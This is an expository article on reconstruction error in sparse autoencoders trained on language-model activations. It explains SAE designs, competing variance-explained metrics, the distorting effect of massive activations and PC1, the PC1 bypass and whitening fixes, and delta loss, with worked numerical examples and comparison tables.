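# Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders across language model families, and its effect on feature-based measurements

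## Sparse autoencoders and the part of an activation they leave out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. SAEs are a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. An SAE rewrites each activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions match something a person can name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention "Arabic text" and citations in scientific papers as early examples. In practice the weighted sum does not match the activation exactly, and the difference is called the reconstruction error.

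### What a language model carries from layer to layer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training lowers the model's cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over a large body of text. The loss is in nats because the logarithm is natural. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and at a probability of one tenth it is about 2.30 nats.

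Most SAE work describes a transformer's computation in the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector and then updates these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts read from these vectors through linear projections and add their outputs back to them. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear map turns it into scores for the next token, which determine the probabilities.

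What a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so the stream is a natural place to look for what the model has computed so far. But many more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues count about 100 times as many neurons in the first half of a 50-layer model as dimensions in its stream. Below, "activation" means the vector x at one token and one layer, usually from the residual stream, although researchers also train SAEs on the outputs of attention and MLP layers.

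### Why researchers expect a sum of many sparse directions

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. An n-dimensional space can contain at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model seems to represent far more than n features.

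Superposition is proposed to let a model represent more features than it has dimensions by allowing their directions to overlap slightly. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the number of directions that are perpendicular to within a fixed tolerance grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature then looks like faint activity in all the features whose directions overlap with it. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, few are active together and interference stays low.

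In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. Recovering features stored this way requires a nonlinear step. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that when two sparse features share a single dimension, every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a readout with a simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly as they become sparser.

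The evidence from real language models is less direct. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which is roughly what one would expect if features outnumber neurons. But Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy results would generalise, and some representations fit the sparse-sum description badly. Shi and colleagues, for example, discuss days of the week and months of the year that lie on circles in two-dimensional subspaces. The sparse sum is a working assumption, and an SAE produces a sparse sum whether or not that assumption is true.

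### Encoder, decoder and training loss

An SAE has two steps. For an activation x with n numbers and a dictionary of M latents, with M usually much larger than n:

z = σ(Ux + b)  (encoder)

x̂ = Dz + c  (decoder)

The matrix U and the bias b turn the activation into M scores, where M is the width of the SAE. The function σ sets most of the scores to zero, and the resulting vector z gives the strength of each latent on this token. Each column of D is one latent's direction in activation space, so the reconstruction x̂ is a constant vector c plus the sum of the active latents' directions, weighted by their strengths. The average number of active latents per token is the SAE's L0.

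*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's open suite of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, with widths from about 16,000 to one million and target L0 values from 10 to 150. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. Researchers choose these widths, so they are not counts of the model's features. Partly for that reason, McDougall and colleagues use the word "latent" to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the feature they hope it represents.

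Training minimises, over a large sample of activations,

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z).

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty that grows as z becomes less sparse, and λ sets the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. The three dominant designs differ in σ and S.

The original recipe, which Bricken and colleagues used, combines ReLU with an L1 penalty. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and the L1 penalty is the sum of the latents' strengths. Consider one latent with a direction of length one, at right angles to the other active directions, whose best strength would be a if there were no penalty. Minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. So weak latents drop out, as intended, but strong ones also shrink by λ/2. This shrinkage adds to the reconstruction error even where the SAE has found exactly the right direction.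 (Training also has to fix the length of the columns of D. Otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by making z smaller and D larger.)

TopK, designed by Gao and colleagues, keeps each token's k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals k. The loss is the squared error alone, with no penalty to tune. A variant called BatchTopK selects the largest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

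JumpReLU gives every latent its own threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero and scores above it pass through unchanged, which avoids the shrinkage. The penalty is the number of active latents. This count does not respond to small changes in a threshold, so it gives no gradient to train it. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) therefore estimate the gradient of the expected loss from scores close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 latents, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs at the same L0. The designs are closely related. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives ReLU from an L1 penalty, and both TopK and JumpReLU from a penalty on the number of active latents.

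Every SAE design trades sparsity against accuracy. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that, for a given training method and width, making the code sparser typically makes the reconstruction worse. Eliminating the error would be easy if nothing else mattered. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as k, the number of active latents, approaches the number of dimensions. They add that an infinitely wide SAE could reproduce everything with a single active latent by covering the whole space with directions, but it would reveal no useful structure. People who use SAEs accept some error in exchange for a short list of latents they can read.

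### The identity x = x̂ + e

Write e for the reconstruction error, x − x̂. Then

x = x̂ + e

holds exactly, for every activation and every SAE, because e is by definition whatever x̂ misses. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition in this form, and in their own SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M the error accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance of x. Other authors call e the "residual", which invites confusion with the residual stream, or the SAE's "dark matter".

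A three-dimensional example shows what e can contain. Let x = (3, 2, 1), and let the SAE have width four, c = 0, and TopK with k = 2. Each latent's score is the dot product of x with the latent's direction, plus a bias.

| Latent | Direction | Dot product with x | Bias | Score | Strength after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
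| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1, 0) | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |

Two latents are active, and the rest is arithmetic:

x̂ = 2.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.0 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 1.2, 1.6)

e = (3, 2, 1) − (2.8, 1.2, 1.6) = (0.2, 0.8, −0.6)

‖e‖² = 0.04 + 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.04

The squared error of 1.04 is about 7 percent of the squared length of x, which is 14. Latent 1 being slightly too weak accounts for 0.04 of the error. The other 1.00 lies along the direction of latent 3, which TopK set to zero. Plain ReLU would have kept latent 3 active at a strength of 0.3, reducing the squared error to 0.53 but using three active latents instead of two.

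Suppose latent 3 stands for French text. The activation has a component of 1.0 in that latent's direction, but the latent's strength is zero and the reconstruction has no component in that direction. Anyone who looks only at the latents will conclude that the model did not represent French here, although it did, and the missing component is in e.

Researchers usually summarise the error over many tokens as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. They separately measure the harm to the model's predictions as delta loss, the rise in cross-entropy when x̂ replaces x.

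### Measurements that use latents in place of the activation

A feature-based measurement is any quantity computed from latents instead of the full activation. Researchers use these measurements to count or detect concepts, to compare models, and to trace or change a model's computation.

Counting is the simplest feature-based measurement. A researcher picks a latent that seems to represent a concept, runs texts through the model, and records where the latent is active. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines a latent's frequency as the share of documents in which it is active on more than one token. To detect a concept, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the latents whether a text mentions, for example, dogs. Peng and colleagues observe that a reconstruction encodes strictly less information about a token than the original activation,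 which puts such a probe at a disadvantage. They still recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance.

Comparisons between models often use the same counts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* subtracts one set of latent frequencies from another to find what distinguishes the answers of Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The SAE method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) feeds the responses of two models to a single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and picks out the latents whose frequencies differ most. One SAE handles both sets of text, and the reconstruction error is in the reader's activations. Other methods use the activations of the models being compared. For example, a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, can learn one dictionary for the activations of several models at once, and *Reference Feature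 Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses sparse features as audit variables across a panel of models.

Marks and colleagues trace a computation by treating latents as parts of the model. They estimate how much each latent affects an output, such as the preference for "is" over "are" after a singular subject, and keep the influential ones as a "circuit". Researchers can also change a computation by setting a latent to zero or increasing its value. Anthropic increased the strength of a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in a chatbot, which then worked the bridge into its responses.

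All of these measurements normally use x̂ or its latents and drop e. Counts and frequency comparisons cannot include e because it has no dictionary entry to label or count. Circuit research is a partial exception. Marks and colleagues keep the error as an extra node in their circuits, and found that removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model. For similar circuits, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes e once on the original input and holds it fixed, so that the model gives the same outputs with SAEs in place as without them. Even then, the explanation consists of latents, and nobody has described what is in the error that keeps the model working.

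How much leaving out e matters depends on the question being asked as well as on the size of e. In the example above, x̂ gives exactly the right answer about latent 2, nearly the right answer about latent 1, and the wrong answer about latent 3, although the error is 7 percent in all three cases. McDougall and colleagues include measuring how much SAEs miss, and how much that matters in practice, among the field's open problems. For any particular count, comparison or circuit, the problem is to determine when dropping e changes the answer.

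## Measuring the error, and how a few very large activations distort the measure

The reconstruction error e is a different vector at every token, so scoring an SAE means reducing many vectors to one number. Researchers usually square the length of e at each token and average over a large sample. The result is the mean squared error:

MSE = E‖x − x̂‖²

where E stands for the average over tokens. MSE depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation and every reconstruction doubled in length, MSE would quadruple, although the SAE would be doing exactly as well as before. Scale does differ a great deal in practice. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, and they note that the lengths of raw activations can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. An MSE from one layer therefore means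 little next to an MSE from another.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) removes the units by dividing by the error of always predicting x̄, the mean activation over the dataset:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

This baseline equals the total variance of the activations. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean. Values above 1 are possible. Explained variance is 1 − FVU, so "99 percent of variance explained" and "an FVU of 0.01" describe the same result.

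### Three denominators in use

Lieberum and colleagues use this baseline, but not every published score does. In *Llama Scope*, a suite of 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) define explained variance as 1 − ‖x − x̂‖²/‖x‖², with no mean subtracted. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI first normalise each token's vector by subtracting the average of its own coordinates and then scaling it to length one. The SAE reconstructs these normalised vectors, and the score is its MSE divided by the error of predicting their mean.

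Two tokens are enough to show how far apart the three scores can be. Let the activations and an SAE's reconstructions be

x₁ = (8, 2, 2, 0), x̂₁ = (8, 1, 2, 0)

x₂ = (16, 0, 4, 4), x̂₂ = (16, 0, 4, 2)

The squared errors are 1 and 4, so the MSE is 2.5. The mean activation is (12, 1, 3, 2), and each token's activation is at a squared distance of 22 from it. The squared lengths of the activations are 72 and 288, which average 180.

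For the OpenAI version, the coordinate averages are 3 and 6. Subtracting them gives (5, −1, −1, −3) and (10, −6, −2, −2), with lengths 6 and 12, so the normalised vectors are (5, −1, −1, −3)/6 and (5, −3, −1, −1)/6. The squared distance from each to their mean is 1/18. Applying the same shift and scale to the reconstructions divides the squared errors by 36 and 144, so both become 1/36.

| Denominator | Used by | Error | Baseline | Unexplained | Explained |
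|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the dataset mean | Lieberum and colleagues | 2.5 | 22 | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| Squared length of x | He and colleagues | 2.5 | 180 | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| Squared distance from the mean, after normalising each token | Gao and colleagues | 1/36 | 1/18 | 50% | 50% |

The same reconstructions explain 99, 89 or 50 percent, depending on the denominator. Dividing by squared length credits the SAE for the large mean, which the constant vector c in the decoder can supply without any latents. This score is never worse than FVU, because E‖x‖² equals the variance plus the squared length of the mean. Dividing by the variance removes that credit, but 16 of the 22 units of variance come from the first coordinate, where the second token is twice as large as the first. Normalising also removes this difference in size, leaving a small difference in the second and fourth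 coordinates, half of which the SAE misses.

(A real SAE trained on normalised vectors would produce other reconstructions. The example keeps them fixed to isolate the effect of the denominator.)

Lieberum and colleagues and He and colleagues both multiply all the activations at a site by a single constant before training. This rescaling is harmless because the constant cancels when the error is divided by the baseline. OpenAI's scaling factor differs from token to token, so it does not cancel.

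### A few enormous values

FVU can mislead even with the right denominator, because a few extreme values can account for nearly all the variance. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call these values massive activations, where an activation is one coordinate of the residual stream at one token. They loosely define a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, on short sentences, at most four of about 40,000 values qualified. The largest had a magnitude of 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2.

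The positions of these values hardly depend on what the text is about. In LLaMA2-7B they are always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, whatever that token is. In Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at other delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of". Their size is nearly constant too. Over 100 long sequences, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

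Massive activations are nearly constant, so they carry little information about a text, but the model depends on them. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in one layer of LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) became infinite, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting them to their mean values instead had almost no effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed biases. Later layers direct much of their attention to the tokens that have these activations, a pattern called an attention sink.

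In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. In other models, such as Phi-2 and OPT, they build up over many layers (*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, 2025). *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a single coordinate in the input to one MLP. The coordinate's position is fixed for a given model, and the MLP's output contains massive activations when the coordinate's value is extreme enough.

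Massive activations add to the variance because only a few tokens carry them. If every token carried the same massive value, it would shift the mean and leave the variance unchanged. When a share p of tokens has an extra vector of length m in a fixed direction, the variance along that direction rises by p(1 − p)m². Suppose, using round numbers chosen to resemble GPT-2, that 1.4 percent of tokens carry an extra vector of length 3,000 and that the ordinary variance between tokens, summed over all directions, is 4,000. The massive activations then contribute 0.014 × 0.986 × 3,000², or about 124,000, which is 97 percent of the total variance.

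The direction along which activations vary most is called their first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that PC1 accounted for between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. This share changes with depth. In Pythia-160M, which has twelve layers, it is 10 percent after the first layer, 93 percent after the fourth and 45 percent after the eleventh. In untrained copies of the model, it stays around 4 or 5 percent.

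### Splitting FVU along PC1

Let v₁ be the unit vector along PC1, and let w₁ be PC1's share of the total variance V. Any error vector is the sum of a part along v₁ and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two parts add up:

‖e‖² = ‖e_PC1‖² + ‖e_content‖²

The variance splits in the same way, into w₁V along PC1 and (1 − w₁)V in all other directions. Each part has its own FVU, which is its share of the error divided by its share of the variance:

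FVU_PC1 = E‖e_PC1‖² / (w₁V)

FVU_content = E‖e_content‖² / ((1 − w₁)V)

Solving these for the two errors, adding them and dividing by V gives

FVU_total = w₁·FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁)·FVU_content

The usual FVU is an average of the FVU along each principal component, weighted by that component's share of the variance. If PC1 holds 99 percent of the variance, all the other components together get 1 percent of the weight.

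SAEs reconstruct PC1 very well, as one would expect when training minimises squared error and one direction has most of the variance. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3 percent of the total error. Dropping the first term leaves

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

This approximation was accurate to within 0.2 percent in every model for which they measured it.

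Qwen-2.5-7B is the extreme case. PC1 holds 99.888 percent of the variance in its middle layer, leaving 0.112 percent for all other directions. Delisle and Tan's SAEs had a total FVU of 0.00037, so they explained 99.96 percent of the variance. Their content FVU was 0.330, so they failed to reconstruct a third of the variance outside PC1. Multiplying 0.330 by 0.00112 gives 0.00037, so nearly all of the total error is content error. The total FVU understated the content FVU by a factor of about 890.

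The word "content" is a slight simplification, but there is evidence for it. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to recognise sentiment, news topic and emotion from the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B. Averaged over four datasets, accuracy was 86.2 percent with the full activation, 86.3 percent with PC1 removed, and 38.7 percent with PC1 alone, which is not much better than guessing. The information about what a text says is therefore mostly in the variance outside PC1.

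### One recipe applied to ten models

Delisle and Tan used one SAE recipe for GPT-2, four Pythia models, two Llama models, two Gemma models and Qwen-2.5-7B, whereas most comparisons of reconstruction error across model families mix SAE designs and training data. They took residual-stream activations from the middle layer of each model on five million tokens of Wikipedia text from WikiText-103, with each passage cut off at 128 tokens. The SAEs were TopK with 64 active latents per token. They were four times as wide as the residual stream, with 2,048 latents for the smallest model and 32,768 for the largest. Training took 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations, and most models had several SAEs with different random seeds.

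For nine of the models, they report total and content FVU on 200,000 held-out tokens:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22.2 |
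| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 891.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The models rank very differently on the two scores. By total FVU, the Qwen SAEs are the best in the table and the Gemma-2-9B SAEs are the worst, with 180 times as much error. By content FVU, the Qwen SAEs are the worst and the Gemma-2-9B SAEs are in the middle. Comparing the model families by total FVU would mostly compare the size of their massive activations.

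Content FVU runs from 11 to 33 percent on these tokens (Delisle and Tan's summary gives 12 to 33 percent). That is a lot of error, but the SAEs did learn something about the content, because they do better than Delisle and Tan's baseline. The baseline uses principal components, the fixed set of perpendicular directions that capture the most variance, and keeps the 64 components outside PC1 with the largest values for each token. It left 36 percent of content variance unexplained in GPT-2 and 47 percent in Qwen, compared with 14 and 32 percent for the SAEs on the same activations.

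The percentages depend on this recipe and are not limits set by the models. The SAEs are small and were trained on five million distinct activations, whereas Lieberum and colleagues trained each of theirs on 4 to 16 billion. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, doubling the width lowered content FVU from 14.9 to 13.1 percent, and doubling the number of active latents lowered it to 11.3 percent. All the results also come from one layer per model and one kind of text. The shared recipe does allow the models to be compared with the SAE design held fixed.

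### Which tokens count

Massive activations occur at very few tokens, and leaving those tokens out can change the score completely. They often occur at the special token that many models add to mark the start of a text. Lieberum et al. exclude start, end and padding tokens from both training and evaluation. He et al. exclude start and end tokens from training.

Skipping the first token solves the problem in some model families but does almost nothing in others. When Delisle and Tan refitted PC1 without the first position, its share of the variance fell from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97 to 4 percent in GPT-2. But it fell only from 96 to 92 percent in Pythia-1.4B and stayed at 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-2B, leaving out all special tokens lowered it from 77 to 15 percent.

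The length of the texts matters for the same reason. If every text begins with one massive token, that token is 1 in 128 when texts are short and 1 in 2,000 when they are long. Delisle and Tan evaluated a single released SAE for Pythia-160M at three lengths:

| Tokens per text | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
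| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

The SAE's total FVU is five times as high on long texts as on short ones, but its content FVU is slightly lower. Two published FVU values for the same SAE could differ this much without either being wrong, so a reported FVU should come with the text length and a list of excluded tokens.

Another approach measures every token but limits the influence of outliers. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) measured 844 SAEs from *Gemma Scope*, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They computed ‖x − x̂‖²/‖x‖² for each token, discarded the highest and lowest 5 percent of these ratios, and averaged the rest to get a trimmed mean. Without trimming, a few tokens with unusually small or large activations dominated the result. For instance, if 99 tokens have a ratio of 0.2 and one has a ratio of 30, the untrimmed mean is about 0.5, more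 than twice the typical ratio.

As a check, Zaher and colleagues repeated their analysis with cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between x and x̂ and does not depend on the length of either vector. It led to nearly the same conclusions about how error varies between layers, as did the median, but the plain mean did not.

Cosine distance ignores errors in length, so a reconstruction that is exactly half of x has a cosine distance of zero even though its squared error is a quarter of x's squared length. A trimmed mean describes typical tokens well, but it excludes the tokens that the SAE reconstructs worst. A researcher looking for rare failures would want to see the whole distribution instead.

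### Content error in released SAEs

Delisle and Tan also measured the ratio of content FVU to total FVU in SAEs released by other groups. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for *Gemma Scope*, *Llama Scope* and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, so the usual score is normally a fair guide to content error in these suites. The ratio was 1.49 for a released Pythia SAE and 2.1 for *Gemma Scope 2*. For Qwen Scope, a suite for Alibaba's Qwen models, it was 98.8 when they included every token.

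A median can hide differences between layers. In layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the ratio was 1.56 for all four *Gemma Scope* SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested. For one of them, a total FVU of 14.6 percent corresponds to a content FVU of 22.7 percent. The *Gemma Scope 2* result comes only from Gemma-3-1B, one of the smallest models in that suite, where the ratio was about 2.1 or 2.2 in two layers and 1.35 in a later one. They excluded special tokens for this model too, so excluding them did not fully solve the problem.

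OpenAI's low ratio depends on its normalisation. For the same GPT-2 SAE, the ratio is 1.03 on the normalised vectors and 10.9 on the original activations. Scaling each token's vector to length one keeps the few tokens with very large activations from dominating the variance, so a score on the normalised vectors mostly reflects the other directions.

Qwen Scope's developers removed extremely long activations from the training data, without stating the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. In the early and middle layers, each cutoff removed about 0.8 percent of tokens and lowered the ratio from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03.

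The very high unfiltered ratios come from the extreme tokens, not from poor reconstruction of ordinary text. In layer 7, with 50 active latents, total FVU on all tokens was 1.02, slightly worse than predicting the mean, and content FVU was 178. With the extreme tokens removed, they were 0.24 and 0.25. The SAE had not trained on the extreme tokens, and its output for them was far off in many directions, including PC1. The approximation 1/(1 − w₁) therefore fails here. It gives a ratio of about 345, but the measured ratio was 175 because roughly half of the error was along PC1.

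Filtering can also make the total score look worse. In layer 18, again with 50 active latents, removing the extreme tokens raised total FVU from 22.5 to 32.9 percent. The SAE was the same, and 32.9 percent better describes its performance on ordinary tokens.

### Taking PC1 out of the SAE's job

The measurements above correct the score without changing the SAE. Delisle and Tan also changed the training, with a method they call PC1 bypass. They subtract the mean from each activation, remove its component along PC1, and train the SAE on what is left. They then add the exact PC1 component and the mean back to the SAE's output. The language model still receives the massive activations it needs, but the SAE does not have to reconstruct them.

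Content FVU fell in all nine models. In Qwen-2.5-7B it fell from 33.0 to 21.8 percent, a relative reduction of 34 percent. In the other eight, the relative reduction was between 0.8 and 4.9 percent. Total FVU also fell, because the error along PC1 is now close to zero and the error elsewhere is smaller.

Bypass probably helps because it frees latents to represent other content. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the standard SAE's 64 active latents had directions that overlapped noticeably with PC1, which left almost none for the content of those tokens. On ordinary tokens, about 27 of the 64 active latents overlapped with PC1 in Qwen, but only about 3 did in GPT-2, which fits the much smaller gain in GPT-2.

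Bypass uses one extra number per token, the coefficient of PC1. To make the comparison fair, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 63 latents plus that coefficient. These kept 99 percent of the improvement in Qwen and 68 to 80 percent in three other models.

Whitening is a more general way to stop one direction from dominating. It multiplies the activations along each principal component by 1/√(λ + ε), where λ is the component's variance, so that all components have similar variance. The small constant ε limits how much this amplifies directions with almost no variance. Delisle and Tan set it to one ten-thousandth of the first principal component's variance. The SAE trains on the rescaled activations, and reversing the transformation returns its output to the original space.

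They compared the two methods with a standard SAE on a separate set of validation texts, at 64 coefficients per token in each case. The first number in each cell is content FVU and the second is total FVU:

| Model | Standard | PC1 bypass | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.7% / 0.43% | 13.4% / 0.43% | 13.4% / 0.49% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1% / 0.91% | 21.9% / 0.90% | 21.8% / 0.95% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3% / 0.040% | 20.2% / 0.025% | 19.6% / 0.096% |
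| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% / 4.40% | 19.5% / 4.34% | 20.0% / 4.91% |

In Qwen, whitening lowered content error about as much as bypass did, but total error rose to 2.4 times the standard value. After whitening, training penalizes an error along PC1 no more than an equal error along any other rescaled direction, so the SAE reconstructs PC1 less precisely. Even a small relative error along PC1 is large in absolute terms. The decomposition implies that about three quarters of the whitened SAE's total error lies along PC1.

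The two methods are similar in Qwen partly because of the chosen ε. All the directions outside PC1 together account for about 0.12 percent of the variance, so at most 12 of them can have a variance above ε. Whitening scales the rest by nearly the same factor. In Qwen, it therefore mainly shrinks PC1 about a hundredfold relative to most other directions, which is close to removing it.

Two simpler forms of preprocessing did not work as well. Normalising each token the way OpenAI does raised content FVU in Qwen from 32 to 47 percent. Leaving extreme tokens out of training had little effect on the reconstruction of ordinary tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, and made it worse in Qwen. The resulting SAEs failed badly on the extreme tokens, as Qwen Scope did, so anyone who trains this way also has to leave those tokens out when using the SAE.

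Bypass also helped crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several sets of activations. In four tests on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, such as two layers or two stages of training, content FVU fell from 35–45 percent to 27–31 percent. These reductions are much larger than the 1.6 percent relative gain for an ordinary SAE on the same model, so PC1 may interfere more with dictionaries that compare sets of activations than with those that describe one set.

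### What a low FVU leaves open

Even with the right denominator and a clear statement of which tokens were included, content FVU is an average weighted by variance, so rare or weak features barely affect it. A feature with strength a on a share p of tokens contributes about p(1 − p)a² to the variance. A feature of strength 10 present on one token in a thousand therefore contributes about 0.1, compared with a total content variance of 4,000 in the GPT-2 example. If an SAE missed this feature completely, its content FVU would rise by only 0.0025 percentage points. Researchers cannot determine from FVU alone whether a reconstruction contains a particular concept.

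A low FVU also does not show that the SAE has found the right latents. For example, one latent with direction (1, 0) exactly reconstructs an activation of strength a along that direction. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength a/1.2, also reconstruct it exactly, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK training does not favor either solution as long as both fit within the limit on active latents. Delisle and Tan found that standard SAEs build PC1 out of such partial directions, and that these directions differ between training runs, which makes rankings of the most important latents unstable. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on latent strengths largely removed this instability while content FVU stayed at 13.9 percent.

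Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare MSE across SAEs with different numbers of latents, because those with more latents can reach a low error more easily. Delisle and Tan cite SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, as evidence that a better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy does not reliably improve concept detection or make latents easier to interpret.

Finally, FVU weights all errors of the same length equally, even though errors in different directions affect the language model's later computation differently. Lieberum and colleagues stress that FVU does not measure this effect, and they use FVU only as a secondary metric. Their primary metric is delta loss, which does reflect the effect.

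## What the error costs the language model in prediction loss

Researchers measure delta loss with an experiment called splicing. They replace x with its reconstruction x̂ inside the model, let the model finish its computation, and check how much worse it predicts the next token.

### Splicing step by step

Splicing requires two runs of the model on the same text:

1. In the first run, the model processes the text as usual. The researcher records the probability it gives to every possible next token at each position.
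2. The second run is identical up to the SAE's layer. There, the SAE encodes and decodes the activation at each position, and x̂ replaces x.
3. The remaining layers run on x̂ with their weights unchanged and produce a second set of probabilities.
4. The researcher compares the two sets.

Because x = x̂ + e, adding e back at step 2 would make the second run identical to the first, so any difference between the runs comes from leaving out e.

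How much the loss increases depends on where the SAE sits. A residual-stream SAE replaces the sum of everything earlier layers have written, so later layers receive only x̂. An SAE for one MLP or attention layer replaces only what that layer adds, and the rest of the stream is unchanged. In the Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs consistently raised the loss more than MLP and attention SAEs did, although FVU was roughly the same at all three sites.

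### Delta loss

Delta loss is the model's cross-entropy loss with the SAE spliced in, minus its loss without it:

Δ = L_spliced − L_clean = E[ln(p/q)]

Here p is the probability the original model assigned to the actual next token, q is the probability the spliced model assigned to that token, and E is the average over tokens.

Delta loss is easier to judge when converted to a change in perplexity, which rises by a factor of exp(Δ). A delta loss of 0.2 nats raises perplexity by about 22 percent, and the correct token keeps, on geometric average, about 82 percent of the probability it had before. One can also divide delta loss by the model's own loss.

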